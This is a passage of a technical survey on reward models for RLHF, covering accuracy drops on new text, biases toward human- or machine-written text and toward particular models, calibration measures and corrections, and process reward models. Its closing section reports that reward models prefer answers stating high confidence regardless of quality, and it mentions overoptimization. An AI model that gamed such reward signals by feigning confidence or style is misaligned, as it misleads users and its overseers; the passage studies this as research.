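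Training on SHP, the dataset of Reddit comments, lowered all three models below their untrained baselines. Results with HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared assistant responses under written guidelines, improved steadily as the budget grew. Training on HH-RLHF gave results in between, even though its data come from the same source as the test.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest three reasons for the SHP failure. Reddit scores reflect visibility, humor and community norms as well as helpfulness. Forum comments also differ in style from assistant answers, so imitating them moves the policy away from what the judge rewards. Finally, the models trained on SHP varied the most in answer length, which suggests that the comments were less consistent examples. Restricting the data to certain topics and filtering it by score didn't close the gap, and the researchers conclude that the problem probably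 lies in the preference labels. But the filtered data still came from Reddit, so forum style could still be the main cause.

The experiment also did not use a separate reward model. The policies could have learned to write like forum users from the imitation step alone, so a reward model trained on SHP might still rank assistant answers reasonably well. Few people want an assistant to write like a Reddit commenter, but people want roughly the same thing from a story whoever writes it, so LitBench avoids part of this problem.

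### Four causes of an accuracy drop

A reward model can agree less often with labels on new text for at least four reasons, each requiring a different check.

| Cause | What differs in the new pairs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar text | The responses differ in ways that the training pairs rarely did | Test a reward model trained on similar text on the same pairs |
| Changed standards | The new judges want different things | Have the new judges label some old pairs |
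| Closer quality | The two responses are more nearly equal | See whether the same judges agree with one another less on new pairs than on old ones |
| Noisier labels | A single label says less about what the judges prefer overall | Collect several labels per pair and take the majority |

Of the four causes of lower accuracy on model writing, only unfamiliar text involves a failure to apply what the reward model learned. If people's standards change, which is called conditional shift in covariate-shift theory, accuracy can fall even if the reward model learned its original target perfectly. Accuracy can also fall because the texts being compared are closer in quality or the human labels are noisier, even if neither the reward model nor people's tastes have changed.

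A reward model's agreement with people's choices can fall substantially when the responses are closer in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that always ranks the truly better response first matches 78% of people's choices when the true gap in score is 1.27, 65% when the gap is half that, and 58% when it is a quarter. The lower figure may still be the relevant one, because during RLHF the reward model mostly compares responses from a single policy, which are often close in quality.

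Noisy labels are easier to deal with. If a single worker picks the better story 60% of the time, the majority of 11 such workers picks it 75% of the time, as long as their errors are independent. A perfect reward model would agree with 60% of individual choices and 75% of majority choices.

LitBench could have largely determined why agreement dropped by having the same 46 workers also judge 40 pairs of Reddit stories. If the reward model had matched about 58% of those choices too, the drop would have come from the labels rather than the machine-written text.

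### Keeping the test pairs fixed

Another way to separate the causes is to compare several reward models on the same test pairs, so that the quality gaps and label noise are the same for all of them. Lin and colleagues report such comparisons on three datasets of responses written by language models. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, crowdworkers labeled HH-RLHF, and users of Chatbot Arena, a website that shows visitors answers from two anonymous chatbots, labeled the Arena data. The table shows the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter *explicit* reward model, meaning one that outputs a score, after training on each dataset.

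| Trained on | UltraFeedback test | HH-RLHF test | Arena test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

The reward model trained on UltraFeedback loses almost 20 points of accuracy when it is tested on HH-RLHF instead of UltraFeedback. Even the model trained on HH-RLHF gets only 70.4% on that test, so about 7 of those points reflect a harder or noisier test. The other 12 come from the mismatch between the two datasets. On the Arena test, the UltraFeedback model does as well as the one trained on Arena data, so there is no mismatch penalty, but the UltraFeedback model had far more training data (340,000 pairs in the full dataset against 22,000).

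The 12-point difference still combines the effects of unfamiliar text and changed standards, because GPT-4 and the crowdworkers may judge responses differently. Lin and colleagues also ran a more controlled test of response shift, in which they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and GPT-4 as the labeler but replaced the responses. One new set came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which served as their supervised model, and the other came from a Llama 3 model after repeated rounds of DPO, which served as their RLHF-trained model.

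On both sets, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one that DPO produces, and the larger experiments with mixed shifts showed the same pattern. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were nearly tied, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. The difference in accuracy on those datasets averaged 3 points and was at most 7.

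A possible reason is that the implicit reward depends on how likely the policy is to produce each exact sequence of words. Some earlier work that Lin and colleagues cite suggests that learning to generate good responses may be harder than learning to tell good from bad. They also used both kinds of reward model to choose training data for a small policy. After two rounds, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

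These results cover a shift from one model's text to another's, so they don't show how accurately a reward model trained on human writing would judge either set of Llama answers. They do suggest that the choice between an explicit and an implicit reward matters more after a shift than before it.

### When the better story is human-written

A reward model may also have to compare a human-written response with a model-written one. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the best story in each of 1,133 sets of four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In 509 sets, a person wrote the best story and language models wrote the other three. In the remaining 624, language models wrote all four.

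Existing reward models did significantly worse on the sets with a human-written winner. Across all sets, the best existing scalar reward model scored 49.7%. Several scored below 25%, which is hard to do without consistently preferring the wrong story, and the lowest scored 14.9%. A reward model that never picked the human-written story and guessed on all the other sets would score about 14%.

Xia and colleagues tested a common method of having a language model score stories. The method found the best story in 94% of the sets containing only machine-written stories but in only 54% of the sets where the best story was human-written, an unusually large gap.

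Part of this gap may come from the labels. For the machine-only sets, four language models ranked the stories, and annotators only checked the ranking unless the models strongly disagreed, so it isn't surprising that another language model mostly agrees with the labels. For the mixed sets, the researchers presumed that the human-written story was the best and asked annotators to confirm this. The annotators were unsure about 91 of the 600 sets, which the researchers dropped. The human-written story remained the winner in all the other 509. If the annotators had ranked all four stories without knowing the presumed answer, some of the machine-written ones might have won. The experiment shows that reward models disagree with these labels more when a person wrote the winner, but some of that disagreement may come from the different labeling methods.

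Xia and colleagues also trained a reward model with human-written stories as the preferred responses and model-written stories as the rejected ones. Training converged quickly, but the model scored below 30% on their test. They suspect that it learned superficial differences in language instead of story quality.

A reward model could plausibly learn to recognize who wrote a story instead of how good it is. If people wrote every preferred story in the training data and models wrote every rejected one, authorship predicts the label perfectly, so the reward model can rely on signs of it such as punctuation, sentence length or favorite phrases. Once it separates the two groups confidently, these pairs barely change it, so further training on them teaches it little about plot or character.

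But a general preference for human writing can't be the whole explanation. A reward model that always picked the human-written story would get all 509 mixed sets right and, by guessing on the rest, score about 59% overall. A model that scored below 30% hadn't learned cues that reliably identify the human-written stories. The cues it did learn may have been specific to the models or writing tasks in its training data.

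The researchers addressed this by making the two stories in a pair more alike. In one type of pair, two language models continued the same story, but only one saw the human author's continuation, and its version was treated as the preferred one. In the second type, a language model made limited changes to a human-written story, such as giving it a worse ending, and the original was preferred. A reward model trained on these pairs and other data scored 75.0%. Replacing the second type with ordinary machine-written pairs lowered the score to 69.9%, the largest drop of any replacement. Contrasts between human and machine text can therefore be useful if most of the wording stays the same.

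The improved reward model did better on the mixed sets but lagged on the machine-only ones. It also tended to select stories with more extreme variation in sentence length than the best stories had. Xia and colleagues think it may treat this variation, which is typical of human writing, as a sign of quality. If so, the model would be relying on another authorship cue, but this one favors human writers.

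### Do automatic judges favor machine-written text?

A preference for machine-written text is a bias only if people don't share it. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared people's ratings with those of a zero-shot judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. With authorship hidden, both rated 100 Reddit stories and 100 stories by five recent language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 11 aspects of creativity.

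| Average rating (1–5) | People: human-written | People: model-written | Judge: human-written | Judge: model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge rated the model-written stories significantly higher on all 11 aspects, while people did so on only two, authenticity and elaboration. No Llama model wrote any of the stories, so the judge wasn't favoring its own output.

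The size of the bias is harder to determine than its direction. For overall creativity, the gap is about the same for people (0.11 points) as for the judge (0.10). The judge's gap is statistically significant because its ratings hardly vary; it gave every model-written story the maximum of 5. But on novelty, the judge's gap is more than four times as large as people's, and on surprise, people leaned slightly in the opposite direction from the judge.

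The human ratings also have weaknesses. Each story received only 2.2 ratings on average, so the study could easily have missed real differences. The human-written and model-written stories answered different prompts. 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in Italian, so many may have read Gemini 3 Pro's translations of the human-written stories instead of the originals. If so, the study may understate how much people's opinions of the original texts differ.

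Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found no bias toward model-written text in web search. They took 4,000 search queries, each paired with a passage written before modern AI writing tools became common. One Gemini model rewrote each passage, and another rated how relevant the original and rewritten versions were to the query. The rewritten passages got no higher ratings, and slightly more of them landed in the lower categories. When the researchers substituted the rewritten text into a ranking of search results, the ranking's score didn't change significantly.

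This design controls for content better than the story study because it compares two versions of each passage with nearly the same content. But relevance depends mainly on content, so a judge could like machine-written prose and still rate both versions equally relevant. In creative writing, style is a large part of what people judge. The two findings are therefore compatible, and the story study is probably the better guide to reward models that score general quality. Still, each study used a single judge for its authorship test, and neither judge was a reward model trained on preference pairs.

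Balog and colleagues did find that language-model judges strongly favored search rankings produced by other language models. They compared these rankings with one that sorted the results by human relevance labels. On the 2019 queries, human assessors' judgments gave the human-label ranking a score of 0.892 and the best language-model ranking 0.747. The strongest Gemini judge reversed the order, giving the human-label ranking 0.864 and the best language-model ranking 0.947. Both rankings contained the same texts, so the judge must have favored how the language models ranked the passages, not who wrote them. A reward model and a policy could similarly share mistakes about what makes an answer good, even if the reward model doesn't recognize machine-written text.

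A better test for stories would combine the two designs. Researchers could use a model to reword human-written stories without changing the plot, then have people and a trained reward model compare the versions. Any preference that only the reward model showed would be a bias toward the wording.

### Biases toward particular models

Reward models can overrate some language models much more than others. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) scored answers from many models with five reward models and compared each model's average score with its Chatbot Arena rating, which comes from users' votes. Higher-rated models generally got higher scores, but Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained with a variant of DPO, sometimes outscored much stronger models.

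To measure the bias, the researchers compare two win rates. Arena ratings imply how often users would prefer one model's answers to another's. Call this $P$, and call the win rate implied by the reward model's scores $\hat P$. The *mismatch degree* is

$$\frac{|\hat P - P|}{\max(P,\, 1-P)}$$

When the small Gemma model was compared with GPT-4o-mini, the mismatch between the reward model's win rate and the one implied by Arena ratings ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models. If the Arena ratings implied that Gemma should win 40% of the time, a mismatch of 0.64 in its favor would mean that the reward model had it winning 78% of the time. For the reward model with the highest mismatch, the figure was 0.32 for math and reasoning, 0.54 for creative writing and 0.89 for factual questions.

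The bias seems to extend to a whole class of models. When Zhu, Tan and colleagues scored 228 models, the top 60 included many small, preference-optimized models. These may have ranked high because they were trained on similar preference data, or because optimization had already moved them toward outputs that reward models score highly. In the second case, the bias would be an early sign of overoptimization.

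Style explains some of the bias. When the most biased reward model chose between answers from Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, emojis appeared in 2.4 times as many preferred responses as rejected ones. The researchers adjusted the scores of all Gemma answers by a constant so that the overall win rate matched the Arena ratings, then trained the reward model on the corrected choices. Its accuracy on a chat benchmark rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. But in the corrected data, emojis appeared in only 0.6 times as many preferred responses as rejected ones, so the correction may have partly replaced a bias toward emojis with a bias against them. It also assumes that Arena users' average votes are the right standard for every kind of prompt.

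Reward models may pick up these biases from ordinary training data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of a dataset. Each preference pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was missing from 5. This let them measure *counterfactual memorization*, which is how much better the reward model predicted a pair's label when that pair was in its training data.

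The PRISM dataset contains responses from 21 language models. Which models wrote the two responses in a pair was one of the strongest predictors of whether the reward model memorized that pair. The reward model had learned which models people usually prefer and applied this to new pairs, but it had to memorize the exceptions, where a usually popular model lost. Similarly, it predicted by default that the longer or more compliant response would win, and it memorized cases where a short answer or a refusal won.

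Test accuracy can overstate how well a reward model judges quality if it has learned to recognize which model wrote a response. Suppose people prefer model X's response to model Y's in 70% of pairs. A reward model that only recognizes the two models' styles, and always picks X, gets 70% right on new pairs from X and Y, but only 50% when both responses come from the same model. In RLHF, both responses usually come from the same model, the policy.

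Verhoeven and colleagues therefore recommend testing reward models on responses from language models whose outputs weren't in the training data. Any language model meets this condition if the reward model was trained only on human-written stories. Such a reward model can't have learned which language model usually wins, so LitBench's 78% isn't inflated in this way.

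## Whether the reward model's confidence can be trusted on new text

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response in a pair gets the higher score. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and that probability can become unreliable on new text even if the ranking stays good. If the reward model is *calibrated*, people prefer the higher-scoring response in 80% of the pairs to which it assigns a probability of 80%.

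Calibration matters more for some uses than for others. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that best-of-n needs only the order of the scores. But a developer who uses the reward model for clear cases and sends doubtful ones to people needs probabilities that show which are which. Reinforcement learning is also sensitive to the size of the gap between two responses' scores. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7, and a gap wrongly inflated to 2 multiplies them by about 55.

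### Three measures

Let $q_i$ be the probability that the reward model assigns to one response in pair $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if people prefer that response and 0 if they don't. The three common measures over $n$ pairs are

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\big| \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac1n\sum_i (q_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac1n\sum_i \big[y_i\log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\big]$$

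*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In each bin it compares the average probability ($\text{conf}_b$) with the share of pairs in which people preferred the response ($\text{acc}_b$), then averages the differences, weighting each bin by its number of pairs, $n_b$. The *Brier score* and *log loss* compare each prediction with its own outcome. Lower is better for all three.

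Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can make a useless predictor look good. Suppose one reward model gives each response in every pair a 0.5 probability of being preferred, while another gives the response it favors 0.9 and is right 80% of the time. If the responses are in random order, the first model has an ECE of about 0 and the second has an ECE of 0.1, even though only the second helps predict which response people prefer.

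| | Always 0.5 | 0.9, right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Log loss | 0.69 | 0.54 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated but gives the developer no information. The Brier score and log loss correctly rank the second model higher because they are *proper scoring rules*, meaning a predictor gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. For the Brier score, if the true probability is $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the expected score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest at $q = p$. The second term is uncertainty that no predictor can remove, so even a perfectly calibrated reward model has a Brier score above zero when people disagree.

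*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that always predicting the average does at least as well as giving the true probabilities on every previously known calibration measure. In its example, the expected calibration error (ECE) from predicting the average shrinks toward zero as the data grow, while the ECE from giving the true probabilities stays at 1/3 or more. This can happen when each case has its own true probability between 1/3 and 2/3 and ECE puts every distinct prediction in a separate bin. Each bin then holds a single outcome, 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away from the prediction.

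Wider bins avoid this, but *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists other weaknesses. ECE can jump when a prediction moves slightly across the edge of a bin, and it tends to be higher in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated reward model's confidence ranges from 0.5 to 1 and a developer sorts 100 pairs into five equal bins, the ECE will be about 0.07 from chance alone. With 10,000 pairs it will be about 0.007. A developer who compares a large old test set with a small new one may therefore find a higher ECE on the new set even if the model's calibration hasn't changed.

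A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't guarantee a good training signal. *SWE-RM* (2025), which trains a reward model for coding agents, argues that a calibrated reward adds no systematic bias to the policy's updates. Without a further condition, a model that always predicts the average success rate is a counterexample. It is calibrated, but it rewards every response equally, so the expected update is zero and the policy learns nothing.

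### Temperature and Platt scaling

If a reward model ranks well but its probabilities are too extreme, a developer can correct them without retraining it. *Temperature scaling* divides the score gap by a constant $T$ before applying the sigmoid:

$$q = \sigma(\Delta / T)$$

Suppose a score gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, but people prefer the higher-scoring response in only 70% of such pairs on new text. A probability of 0.70 corresponds to a gap of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, so the gap must be divided by a temperature of 2/0.85, or about 2.4. The same temperature lowers the probability for a gap of 4 from 0.98 to 0.85, and for a gap of 1 from 0.73 to 0.60. If the reward model is still right 95% of the time at a gap of 4, the correction makes it underconfident there. Temperature scaling works well only if large and small gaps need to be divided by the same number on the new text.

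*Platt scaling* adds a second constant, $b$, giving $q = \sigma(a\Delta + b)$. For preference pairs in random order, $b$ should be zero, because any other value would favor a response for its position in the pair. But a judge that rates single answers as correct or incorrect needs $b$, which shifts all its probabilities up or down.

Neither method can improve accuracy, because dividing every gap by the same positive number doesn't change which response scores higher. In reinforcement learning, dividing the scores by $T$ has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the KL penalty's weight, $\beta$, by $T$. Correcting the overconfidence in the example would therefore be like raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.12. This would keep the policy closer to its starting point, but the policy would still move toward the same mistakes.

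How well a correction works also depends on where its labels come from. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions in real chatbot conversations and fitted a Platt correction on half of a benchmark. On the other half, the ECE was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. The model was also more accurate when it was more confident, scoring 87% on the half of the pairs with the larger score gaps and 77–78% overall. But the correction was fitted and tested on the same benchmark, so neither figure shows how reliable the probabilities would be on different text.

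In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on held-out pairs like those in training. The models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on helpful and harmless data together were slightly underconfident. The researchers concluded that scores could predict how often people would prefer a policy's responses, as long as the text resembled the training data and the scores stayed within the tested range. Training the policy tends to push scores above that range.

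They also found that accuracy fell when both responses in a pair scored highly. This could happen even with a calibrated reward model, because high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, and the model would give such pairs probabilities close to 50%.

### Translated and scrambled text

The translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues also provided an early baseline for calibration under shift. They tested an openly available reward model from the OpenAssistant project on the TL;DR summaries, which were similar to its training data, and on versions with the prompts, the responses or both machine-translated into French, Spanish and German. The last column of the table estimates the model's average confidence by adding the ECE to the accuracy, which is exact if the model was overconfident in every bin.

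| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

If the estimates are right, translating the responses lowered confidence by only 1 point, far less than it lowered accuracy. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy slightly and confidence by more, so calibration improved. The model was also poorly calibrated before any shift, so the shift can't explain most of its calibration error.

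Translation changes a whole response at once, so LeVine and colleagues also altered responses by degrees, randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words. When they changed a small share of the words, accuracy fell faster than confidence and the reward model became overconfident. When they changed more, confidence dropped sharply too, closing the gap with accuracy. On the most heavily altered responses, the model was better calibrated than on normal text. Translating the responses had an effect similar to changing about 15% of their words.

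The good calibration on scrambled text is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If both responses are nearly random words, neither is clearly better, so their scores are close and the predicted probability is near 50%. Accuracy is also near 50%, so ECE is low, just as it is for a predictor that always gives 0.5. LeVine and colleagues also warn that the original labels may not apply to heavily scrambled summaries, and that random word changes don't represent any real-world shift.

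Still, the pattern is a bad sign for a policy that drifts gradually, because its text would enter the region of overconfidence first. It might never reach the region where confidence collapses, since the KL penalty keeps its text fluent. Unlike random changes, a policy also moves toward whatever scores highly, so there is no reason to expect its responses to lose their large score gaps just because they have become unusual. A developer who waits for average confidence to fall may therefore get no warning. LeVine and colleagues found that a different function of the raw scores detected scrambled text better than confidence did.

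This experiment used one reward model and one kind of task, and translation may have hidden real differences in quality between summaries. It is good evidence that a reward model's confidence can fail to match its accuracy, but we can't infer much from it about how large the mismatch would be for a current reward model.

### Moving a correction to a new task

A developer could fit a temperature on old labels and hope that it still works on new text. Afrin and Shihab tested this with 13 language models as judges, each of which gave a probability that an answer was correct. They fitted a correction on one kind of task and applied it to another, using eight kinds that included math problems, code, summaries and yes-or-no questions. The main experiment had eight small judges and 56 ordered pairs of tasks, for 448 transfers. Four larger judges, one commercial model and a repeat of the main experiment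 with answers from a different language model brought the total to 1,176.

The first test was whether the *accuracy gap*, the difference between the two tasks in how often the judged answers are correct, could serve as a simple warning sign. There is some reason to think it could, because calibration error is always at least the difference between the share of answers that are correct and the average probability the judge assigns. Suppose these two figures match on the old task. If the share of correct answers is 20 points lower on the new task but the average probability is only 5 points lower, the calibration error there is at least 15 points.

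The bound is uninformative if the average probability also falls by 20 points, and the calibration error can be large even when the accuracy gap is zero. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. On the old task, these probabilities match how often the answers are correct. On the new task, the answers rated 0.25 are correct 75% of the time and those rated 0.75 are correct 25% of the time. Half of all answers are correct on both tasks, so the accuracy gap is zero, but the calibration error on the new task is 0.5.

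In the experiments, the accuracy gap had a correlation of 0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.55) with how much a transferred Platt correction worsened the Brier score. With the second model's answers, the correlation was 0.09. The researchers measured the gap and the change in Brier score on separate answers. Using the same answers for both would have raised the first correlation to 0.44, so an ordinary analysis could easily have made the accuracy gap look more useful than it is.

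Afrin and Shihab also turned the bound into a certificate that rejects a correction when its calibration error must exceed some tolerance. To make false rejections rare, the certificate subtracts a margin for sampling error in each estimated average. With 16 labels from each task, these margins total about 2.7, so the certificate can't reject anything because the accuracy gap is never more than 1. With 1,024 labels from each, the margins still total about 0.33. In simulations with a tolerance of 0.10, the certificate rejected only 13% of the bad corrections with 1,024 labels from each task, and none with 256 or fewer.

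Fitting a new correction on the target task used labels much more efficiently. The table shows the average Brier score over the 448 main transfers, calculated from the reported changes. It also shows the *harm rate*, the share of transfers in which the correction made the Brier score worse.

| Correction | Fitted on | Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Platt | Old task | 0.362 | 0.34 |
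| Temperature | Old task | 0.267 | 0.13 |
| Temperature | All tasks except the new one | 0.251 | 0.17 |
| Platt | 16 labels from new task | 0.278 | 0.12 |
| Temperature | 16 labels from new task | 0.243 | 0.09 |

Afrin and Shihab emphasize the drop in the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.09, but this comparison changes both the method and the labels. Most of the drop comes from replacing Platt scaling with temperature scaling, which lowers the harm rate to 0.13 without new labels. The new labels matter more for Platt scaling, where they reduce the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12. This is probably because Platt scaling's second constant adjusts the judge to how often answers are correct on the old task, and that rate may be wrong for the new one.

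The Brier scores are a reason for more caution, because a judge that always gave a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25, better than the uncorrected judges and almost as good as the best correction. Temperature scaling probably helped mainly by pulling overconfident probabilities toward 0.5. That is better than false confidence, but the corrected probabilities provide little information for deciding which answers to trust.

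A better Brier score didn't lead to better decisions either. In one test, the judges accepted an answer when its probability was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, which carried a fixed penalty. A Platt correction fitted on the other tasks pushed many probabilities below the threshold, so the judges accepted 37% of answers instead of 74%, and the average penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

The main judges had 1 to 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than the best current models. Stronger judges started with better probabilities, and corrections fitted on the old task were more likely to make those probabilities worse. For the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on the old task raised the Brier score, where lower is better, in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 new labels lowered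 it by 0.052 and never raised it. This trend is suggestive at best, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only judge of its strength.

*Pause and Reflect* (2026) found something similar for language models' confidence in their own answers. It sets a rule for when a model should answer or abstain, so that errors stay below a chosen rate. When the rule was fitted on easier problems and applied to harder ones, two models made several times as many errors as intended. A rule fitted on harder problems was too cautious on easier ones. After the rule was refitted on 25 labeled problems from the new set, errors stayed below the chosen rate in every case, although the models answered fewer questions.

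Such small samples can fit one or two constants, but not precisely. In the temperature example, 16 labels at a gap of 2 would measure the 70% accuracy with a standard error of 11 points. The fitted temperature would be 5.5 if the measured accuracy were 59%, and 1.4 if it were 81%. With 100 labels, the one-standard-error range narrows to between 1.9 and 3.1. The evidence also comes from judges that rate single answers. Afrin and Shihab say pairwise preferences need their own calibration target, so the exact numbers may not carry over to ordinary reward models.

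### Confidence while the policy trains

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured whether calibration survives training, which measurements on fixed datasets can't show. They tested a judge built by their employer, FuturixAI. The judge is a 26-billion-parameter model that estimates the probability that a math answer is correct without seeing the answer key. They fitted a Platt correction on 1,024 answers from four other language models and then kept it fixed.

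The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps, using the judge's probabilities as the reward. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and rewards each one according to how far its score is above the group's average. The researchers also checked each of the 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key, but the results didn't affect the reward. For comparison, they trained a second policy using a judge built on the same underlying model, with probabilities taken from that model's ordinary next-word predictions.

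FuturixAI's judge had an expected calibration error of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.141 and 0.106 for the comparison judge. The two judges scored different answers, because each scored the policy it was training, but the gap in calibration is probably too large for that to explain. The average reward from FuturixAI's judge also stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below its policy's true accuracy throughout training. This is the most direct evidence that a reward can stay roughly calibrated as a policy changes.

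The same judge became overconfident in a second experiment, which used only the 1,758 training problems that the starting policy mostly failed. It gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. It still ranked answers well, scoring a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 89% of the time.

A change in how often answers are correct could explain both results. In the data used to fit the correction, 36% of answers were correct. If 17% are correct instead, and the features of an answer are otherwise equally informative, an answer that had a 0.50 probability of being correct now has a probability of only 0.27. In the main experiment the policy probably got most problems right, since it started at 72% on a standard test, so by the same reasoning we would expect the slight underconfidence the researchers saw. But correcting for the share of correct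 answers isn't a general solution. When Afrin and Shihab tried it without new labels, it made the Brier score worse in 49% of transfers.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested the correction fitted on math on four other subjects. It lowered their judge's ECE on all four but raised the comparison judge's ECE on all four. Even their judge was overconfident about code: only 74% of the code answers it rated above 0.9 were correct. Refitting the correction on 100 code labels lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. They suggest that a judge that reads code without running it can't detect the unusual cases that make the code fail, and that a better correction wouldn't fix this.

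Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. The policy trained with FuturixAI's judge reached 76.8% on the standard test, and the one trained with the comparison judge reached 75.5%, a difference well within the noise of a single run. GRPO learns from differences between the scores of answers to the same problem, so an error that raises or lowers all the scores equally has no effect. In 57% of the groups of answers, all were correct or all were wrong, which left little for a better judge to distinguish.

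These results come from math problems with an answer key, using one random seed, 100 training steps and a judge much larger than the policy. A reward model for stories has no answer key, and a longer run could move the policy much further. The experiment also tests only the shift from earlier to later model-written text, so it doesn't show whether a reward model trained on human writing would start out calibrated on a policy's responses.

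### When the correct probability depends on the policy

Some reward models have a target that changes with the policy. A *process reward model* scores an unfinished solution, and developers often interpret the score as the probability that continuing will lead to a correct answer. That probability depends on which model finishes the solution, since a strong model may recover from a poor start that a weak one can't. The reward model receives only the problem and the steps so far, so it has to give the same score whichever model continues. A change of policy is therefore a conditional shift, because the correct score changes while the input stays the same.

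Park and colleagues measured the true probability that an unfinished solution would succeed by having language models continue it many times and counting the correct endings. Two well-known process reward models overestimated this probability, especially for weaker models and for harder problems unlike their training data. Temperature scaling didn't fix this adequately, so the researchers retrained the reward models' last layer to estimate a range for the probability, letting developers act on a cautious lower value.

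A developer who uses the reward model's probability to decide how many solutions to sample will sample too few if that probability is an overestimate. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, reaching a 95% chance of at least one correct solution takes $\log(0.05)/\log(1-p)$ attempts, rounded up. With a score of 0.5, the developer would make 5 attempts. If the true probability is 0.1, 29 attempts are needed, and 5 give a 41% chance of success.

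*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) also corrected such scores for six different language models. Its method reduced calibration error overall, except where the original scores were already good, and helped the weakest models most. The results on competition problems are more convincing than those on the familiar test set, which includes data used to fit the correction.

As a policy improves during training, these scores would gradually become too low, even if its writing style didn't change. Ordinary reward models avoid this problem because they score finished responses, whose quality doesn't depend on what the policy would write next.

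### Differences between prompts

A reward model can be well calibrated on average but miscalibrated on each kind of prompt. Suppose it gives its preferred response a probability of 0.8 in every pair, and is right 95% of the time on one kind of prompt and 65% on another. If the two kinds are equally common, it is right 80% of the time overall and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the policy learns separately how to answer each kind, so the reward model's scores push it too hard on the second kind and not hard enough on the first. A single temperature can't fix this, because the first kind needs larger gaps between scores and the second needs smaller ones.

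Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) define calibration differently in *InfAlign*. For them, a score of 0.8 should mean that a response beats 80% of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, according to the reward model itself. To look for differences between prompts, they sampled 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and compared scores with ranks, using a reward model trained on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data. Scores and ranks differed substantially for most prompts, by amounts that varied from prompt to prompt.

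The same score can mean an exceptional response to one prompt and an ordinary one to another. Replacing each score with its rank among 100 responses sampled from the starting policy puts all prompts on the same scale, and Balashankar and colleagues report that this improved trained policies on helpfulness and harmlessness. The ranks don't show whether the reward model picks the wrong responses, because they come from its own scores. And once a later policy's responses outscore all 100 samples, they all get the maximum rank of 1, so the ranks no longer distinguish between them.

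### Answers that sound confident

A reward model can also reward the policy for expressing confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025) by adding a stated confidence from 0 to 10 to each answer in a standard benchmark. When they gave ArmoRM two copies of a good answer that differed only in stated confidence, it preferred the high-confidence copy 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy 89 times. It also preferred the high-confidence copies of the worse answers, which deserve less confidence, by 2,598 to 374.

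Adding a line about confidence to each answer often changed the ranking. ArmoRM scored the better answer higher in 92% of the original pairs. That fell to 41% when the better answer had a line expressing low confidence and the worse one had a line expressing high confidence. For a policy trained with DPO and used as an implicit reward model, the share fell from 75% to 64%.

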